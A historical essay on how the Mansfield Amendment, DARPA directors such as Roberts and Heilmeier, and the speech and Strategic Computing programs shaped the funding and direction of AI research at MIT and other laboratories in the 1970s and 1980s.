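According to the National Research Council, NSF only partly made up for the Pentagon's cuts in computing. The Council reports that NSF's Office of Computing Activities increased its spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973. Over the same period the office lost its educational programs, and by 1973 its total budget had fallen to $10 million, half of what it had been a year earlier. IPTO alone had $23 million in 1970, so an AI laboratory that lost its ARPA money could not have expected NSF to replace it.

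It is also unclear which computing programs moved. The National Research Council says several of the Pentagon's basic research programs in computer science went to NSF because of the amendment, but it doesn't name them. ARPA disqualified nothing in the 1970 review, so any programs that moved directly because of it must have come from the armed services. If ARPA programs moved later, they moved under the looser law, which would have allowed the Secretary of Defense to keep them.

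### Did the amendment end free AI research?

No MIT AI project is known to have ended because of the amendment. ARPA paid for most of the AI Group's work and approved all of its own projects in the 1970 review, so the review can't have canceled the group's main contract. GAO describes only a few of the 434 rejected projects, so the group might have lost a small award from one of the military services, but there is no sign that it did.

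The National Research Council gives both of the usual readings of the amendment. Some program managers expected only to rewrite their project descriptions to emphasize applications more, and the Council thinks they were frequently right. GAO's findings strongly support this for 1970. But the Council also argues that the amendment and the mood that produced it shortened the time horizons of defense research over the longer term, which would mean the amendment had more effect as a signal than through its enforcement.

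IPTO's director, Lawrence Roberts, and his successors reportedly now had to justify AI research by its immediate usefulness to the military. Section 203 did not require immediate usefulness, and by late 1970 research needed only a potential relationship to a military function. Still, an official defending a budget might reasonably have felt safer citing an immediate use. According to the Council, the amendment and the spirit of the time also gave some members of Congress an opportunity to question AI research, especially programs that played chess and checkers.

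The law's effect is hard to isolate, mainly because pressure came from several sources at once. Roberts became head of IPTO in 1969, and his formal AI program had its own budget line. That alone brought more scrutiny, because someone had to report on the program and defend it to the Pentagon and Congress. The war was also squeezing the Pentagon's research budgets. One program manager remembered "tremendous pressure" during the 1970s to produce work that looked as if it would soon have applications, but the Council connects his remark with George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, rather than with Mansfield.

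The researchers also placed the end of their freedom later than 1969. The National Research Council writes that McCarthy, Minsky and Allen Newell, who led AI research at Carnegie Mellon, could see their laboratories' work as essentially unfettered by immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years of ARPA funding. Counting from 1963, that means until sometime between 1973 and 1978. Minsky's "entire decade" of uncompromised science ended in about 1973, if he also counted from 1963. The Council adds that ARPA's money for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon "did not cease or even diminish much", although ARPA increasingly wanted interim reports and tangible results.

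Any lasting effect the amendment had on the MIT laboratory most likely came through paperwork. In January 1970, ARPA's director ordered that every request for a new or extended project include a section on its relevance to the agency's mission, clearly describing how the work related to a specific military function. Licklider had needed only one broad argument for all of IPTO's research. Now ARPA had a stated military purpose on file for each project, and a less sympathetic manager could ask what the project had done to serve it.

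## What did DARPA want from the laboratory in the 1970s, and how did the laboratory respond?

Around 1970 or 1971, ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, began asking what AI had done for him lately. Edward Feigenbaum, who led AI projects at Stanford, described the episode in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989). Researchers exchanged drafts of an answer over the ARPANET, ARPA's new computer network, until they had "a big, fat document". Feigenbaum thought one program, DENDRAL, had won Lukasik over. It worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements and, for some classes of molecule, rivaled expert chemists. DENDRAL was Feigenbaum's own project, and he admitted that his view was very Stanford-centered.

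Lukasik's question came about four years before George Heilmeier took over the agency and made such questions routine.

### From Roberts to Heilmeier

Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO from 1969 to 1973, wanted research to reach users. While working at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, he had come to feel that the computing group was twenty years ahead of anyone who might use its results. He felt "a pull towards getting more into the real world" (quoted in Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). At IPTO he divided his new AI program into formal subprograms. The researchers began to feel that ARPA was restricting them, and the National Research Council thinks that to some extent it was.

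Roberts later said that the Mansfield Amendment had brought him a lot of paperwork and had made IPTO do more development work alongside its research, to get a mix "such that we could defend it". When he asked Congress for AI money, he emphasized what the work might lead to and played down the theory.

The budget categories show the same change. According to Roland and Shiman, all of IPTO's money in the 1960s was in category 6.1, basic research. By the start of the 1970s, about 40 percent went to applied work, mostly in category 6.2, and in the second half of the decade the applied share was about 60 percent. On these figures, most of the shift came before Heilmeier, though some of the shift may have been relabeling.

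The criticism became public in 1973, when Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI, surveyed the field for Britain's research council. He argued that its successes came from older disciplines, and he especially criticized robotics. The Defense Department then set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI program. The panel included some of the field's leading researchers but raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, which makes its doubts harder to dismiss than his. The National Research Council reports that DARPA moved money out of robotics as a result. This hurt SRI, a California research institute that had committed heavily to robots.

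Licklider, the researchers' old patron, returned in 1974 to run IPTO for a short time. When DENDRAL's results began to look good, he told Feigenbaum to ask for twice as much money. Feigenbaum doubled his request and got it. But Licklider soon reported to a director who didn't offer the "benign neglect" of the 1960s.

### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier was an electrical engineer who had worked on liquid crystal displays at RCA before moving to the Pentagon, where he read the review panel's findings. He became DARPA's director in 1975, or in late 1974 by his own recollection, and stayed until 1977. He read every DARPA order, the document that released money for a project, and said that some of his predecessors had stopped doing so. He also expected proposals to answer a set of questions that he called "the Catechism". In an interview for DARPA (2007), he gave them roughly as follows:

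- What are you trying to do, in plain words?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed?
- If you succeed, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how do you plan to reduce them?
- How long will it take, how much will it cost, and what are the "midterm and final exams"?

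Roland and Shiman give a different set of six questions. Their list includes three about measuring progress and none about national security, so the wording probably changed over the years.

These are sensible questions, and a good scientist could answer most of them. The last was the hard one for AI, because researchers trying to learn how common sense works can explain what they want to know and why it matters, but can hardly say when they will finish.

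Heilmeier and the AI researchers clashed from the start. A delegation told him that his job was to get the money to good people and not ask questions, and he told them this was irresponsible. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He also complained that they wrote no reports from which he could judge their progress and expected money without submitting proposals. The complaint about proposals can't have been true of everyone, because the MIT laboratory had been writing long ones for years.

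Heilmeier then gave the researchers military problems. One was to identify a Morse code operator from the rhythm of the keying, which telegraphers call a "fist". Another was to automate the reading of sonar traces, wiggly lines on smoky paper in which a few experienced Navy people could recognize a submarine. Detecting Soviet submarines was among Heilmeier's highest priorities for the agency. Licklider had talked about a similar Morse code program in the 1960s but never required anyone to build it.

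Heilmeier described a bargain in which some researchers would work on near-term problems, DARPA would keep paying for basic research, and he could tell Congress that the research was producing something useful. He judged the Morse and sonar groups "reasonably successful" but didn't identify them, so his account doesn't show that the MIT laboratory did either job. DARPA also built a simulated Navy command center where the Pacific Fleet could model war games, and linked it by network to other centers.

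It is unclear how generous the bargain felt to the researchers. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Newell, of Carnegie Mellon, discussed Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI. Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier drove Licklider out of the agency and then had great trouble finding a successor. He eventually promoted Licklider's deputy, Dave Russell, an Army colonel with a doctorate in physics. AI researchers resisted the appointment because Russell was not one of them, but they learned to work with him. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, views Heilmeier more favorably, as a mediator who tried to keep AI both useful and research-oriented. Feigenbaum found those years rough, but said that Heilmeier later became AI's most vigorous supporter in industry.

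### Five years of speech research

DARPA's speech program is the clearest case of the new way of funding AI. Roberts started Speech Understanding Research in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisory board, which included Newell and Licklider, recommended a more modest target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by only a few people in quiet surroundings. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow this with a second five-year project.

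Unlike the million dollars a year given to Minsky, this project came with a numerical performance target and a deadline, though the target was not tied to a particular military job. DARPA also had several groups work on the same problem so it could compare their results. The AI Lab was not one of the main contractors, which were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, the System Development Corporation, Bolt Beranek and Newman, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

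At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated Hear What I Mean. SRI and the System Development Corporation had built a system together, but nobody tested it. HARPY came closest to the target and, according to the National Research Council, may even have exceeded it.

But DARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the tests at the start, and they now argued over how the testers had run them. Some of DARPA's managers concluded that the program had failed. DARPA canceled the program's second five years. Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier cut speech research because it had missed its benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with HARPY's results. Newell also remembered speech as the field Heilmeier most wanted to cut, but Newell was hardly neutral. He had helped set the target, and his university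 had built HARPY.

The quarrel shows that a sponsor who pays for a result needs to say in advance what will count as one. DARPA seems to have learned this, because when it returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. Annual evaluations then spread the best methods quickly, though critics thought the evaluations also discouraged researchers from trying anything unusual.

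Heilmeier wanted to know what DARPA could do with AI now, "not 20 years from now", but the speech program's most valuable result took much longer than its five years. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, ignored most of what their colleagues were trying to teach computers about grammar and meaning and used statistics instead. They combined how well a sound matched a word with how likely that word was to follow the ones before it. HARPY grew out of their work. The Bakers took the approach to IBM and eventually to their own company, Dragon Systems. In 1997, about 21 years after the speech program ended, Dragon released a program that took ordinary dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

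### What the AI Lab told ARPA

The laboratory's proposals show how it adapted. The first after the split from Project MAC suggests that the laboratory felt it had little to fear from its sponsor. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) wrote that all their goals came from "the search for principles of intelligent behavior". They promised practical applications in three areas: machines that handle objects under visual control, programs that understand English, and advanced applied mathematics. Neither the list of objectives nor any of the seven section headings mentions a military use, although ARPA's director had ordered a statement of military relevance for every project that January. Program managers in Washington probably supplied the statement.

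Most of the proposal's introduction explains a scientific problem. Vision programs usually worked in stages, finding edges in a picture, grouping them into objects and then identifying the objects, so an early mistake spoiled everything after it. Minsky and Papert wanted the stages to exchange information, an arrangement they called "heterarchy". For example, if an edge faded out as the program followed it, it might be a reflection. That would suggest a smooth, shiny surface, which might help the program identify the object and change how the robot's hand approached it.

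They hoped such a system could eventually make sense of a cluttered desk, run an assembly line, or guide a mobile robot through unfamiliar terrain. They acknowledged that this was far off. Existing systems worked only on simple shapes in good light, and where a problem needed everyday knowledge of space, time or people's wishes, programs could "hardly approach the competence of a small child".

A year later, Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* (1971) reported progress. Their machine had looked at a pile of blocks that partly hid one another, taken it apart, and rebuilt it in mirror image. They were also enthusiastic about Terry Winograd's program, which took instructions in English about a simulated world of blocks. Told to build a steeple, the program could work out that it had to clear the top of a block before putting another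 on it, and find somewhere to put whatever it removed.

In the same proposal, Minsky and Papert admitted that their robotics research, though good for AI, had "not been effective enough in stimulating practical developments". They offered to design a small, complete robotics laboratory that other centers could copy and use for applied research. This offer became a separate request, Minsky's *Mini-Robot Proposal to ARPA*. ARPA presumably funded the start of the work, because the laboratory later asked for money to continue "micro-automation development". The offer came two years before the Lighthill report and about four years before Heilmeier arrived. Minsky and Papert probably wanted to see their robots used, and they had probably also noticed what Lukasik was asking.

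Patrick Winston became the laboratory's director in 1972, two years after finishing his doctorate there. He later joked that some people said he had arranged "a coup d'état" and others that he was "tricked into it", according to MIT Technology Review's *Patrick Winston*. Minsky and Papert still wrote the 1973 proposal, but its first part was now titled "Sub-Projects and Milestones", and the first item after the list of milestones was a demonstration combining language, vision and action. They continued to argue that progress needed theory, but they were also promising their sponsor visible results, again before Heilmeier could demand them.

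By June 1975, the laboratory's language had changed a good deal. Winston (1975), in *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency*, asked for money in four areas:

- large databases and intelligent terminals
- applications of machine vision and manipulation
- basic studies in artificial intelligence
- development of the LISP machine, a computer designed to run LISP, the programming language that most AI researchers used

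Basic studies in artificial intelligence had made up almost the whole proposal in 1970, but they were now one of four items. Databases and terminals were a new main heading, and were easy to connect with command and control. Vision and robotics remained, but as "applications", which was a sensible label when DARPA was moving money out of robotics. The LISP machine suited both the laboratory's programmers, who wanted faster computers of their own, and Heilmeier, who supported LISP machines because they were a product.

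It is difficult to tell from a proposal how much the work changed. Researchers who had spent years building vision systems could continue much the same work under the heading of applications. But some people had to build the databases and the LISP machine, which took time they could have spent studying common sense. The laboratory most likely kept its main interests, renamed some of them, and added engineering projects that DARPA would find easier to defend.

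### Did the money fall?

For MIT, the evidence mostly supports the historian Thomas Haigh, who has argued against the idea that the mid-1970s were an "AI winter", a time when sponsors lost faith in the field and stopped funding it. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly diminished. Feigenbaum told the Charles Babbage Institute that he couldn't remember any budget cuts under Heilmeier, and that if there were any, they were small.

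Roland and Shiman, however, report that DARPA's total funding fell steadily between 1970 and 1976 after adjusting for inflation, and that Heilmeier held IPTO's budget flat while prices were rising quickly. A laboratory that received the same number of dollars every year would have been able to hire fewer people. It is unclear how much the AI Lab itself received each year.

Basic research fared worse than IPTO's total budget. If that budget had stayed the same while the basic share fell from 60 to 40 percent, basic research would have lost a third of its money. This probably explains why researchers remembered the decade as a bad one even though their laboratories stayed open and busy. SRI's roboticists and the speech groups had better reason to call it a winter, since DARPA cut funding for their fields.

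The science of the period doesn't look like an AI winter either. Skinner finds it curious that people inside and outside AI doubted the field during "an immensely fruitful time period". Roland and Shiman prefer "AI Autumn", which seems about right for DARPA. ARPA's attitude to AI also varied from one director to the next, which is one of the subjects of Minsky (1989), *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Minsky*.

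### More money, and more of it applied

In 1979 Robert Kahn, who had helped design the ARPANET, agreed to run IPTO only if its budget would grow. He especially wanted more 6.1 money, to make up for the cuts of the Heilmeier years. By 1982 IPTO's budget had grown to $82 million.

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, for which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on AI and faster computers. To interest the armed services, it chose an application for each of them: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless land vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. About 60 percent of the money went to industry. The National Research Council gives these figures for DARPA's spending on AI research, in millions of dollars; the percentages follow from them:

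| | Basic | Applied | Applied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 56 | 72% |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 78 | 70% |
| 1986 | 41 | 138 | 77% |
| 1987 | 44 | 135.5 | 75% |
| 1988 | 36 | 151 | 81% |

Kahn did get more money for basic research, which roughly doubled by 1987 before falling back. Applied research grew faster and from a larger base. DARPA classified Strategic Computing as applied, but the National Research Council warns that such labels are somewhat arbitrary, so the table probably overstates how practical the work was. The table also covers national funding and doesn't show MIT's share.

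The contractors had trouble meeting the program's milestones, partly because the AI didn't work well enough and partly because it was hard to fit into larger systems. The Army's vehicle needed to see where it was going. Minsky and Papert had described this problem to ARPA in 1970, when they gave guiding a robot through unfamiliar terrain as one example of what a theory of vision might make possible, but they had set no date for achieving it.
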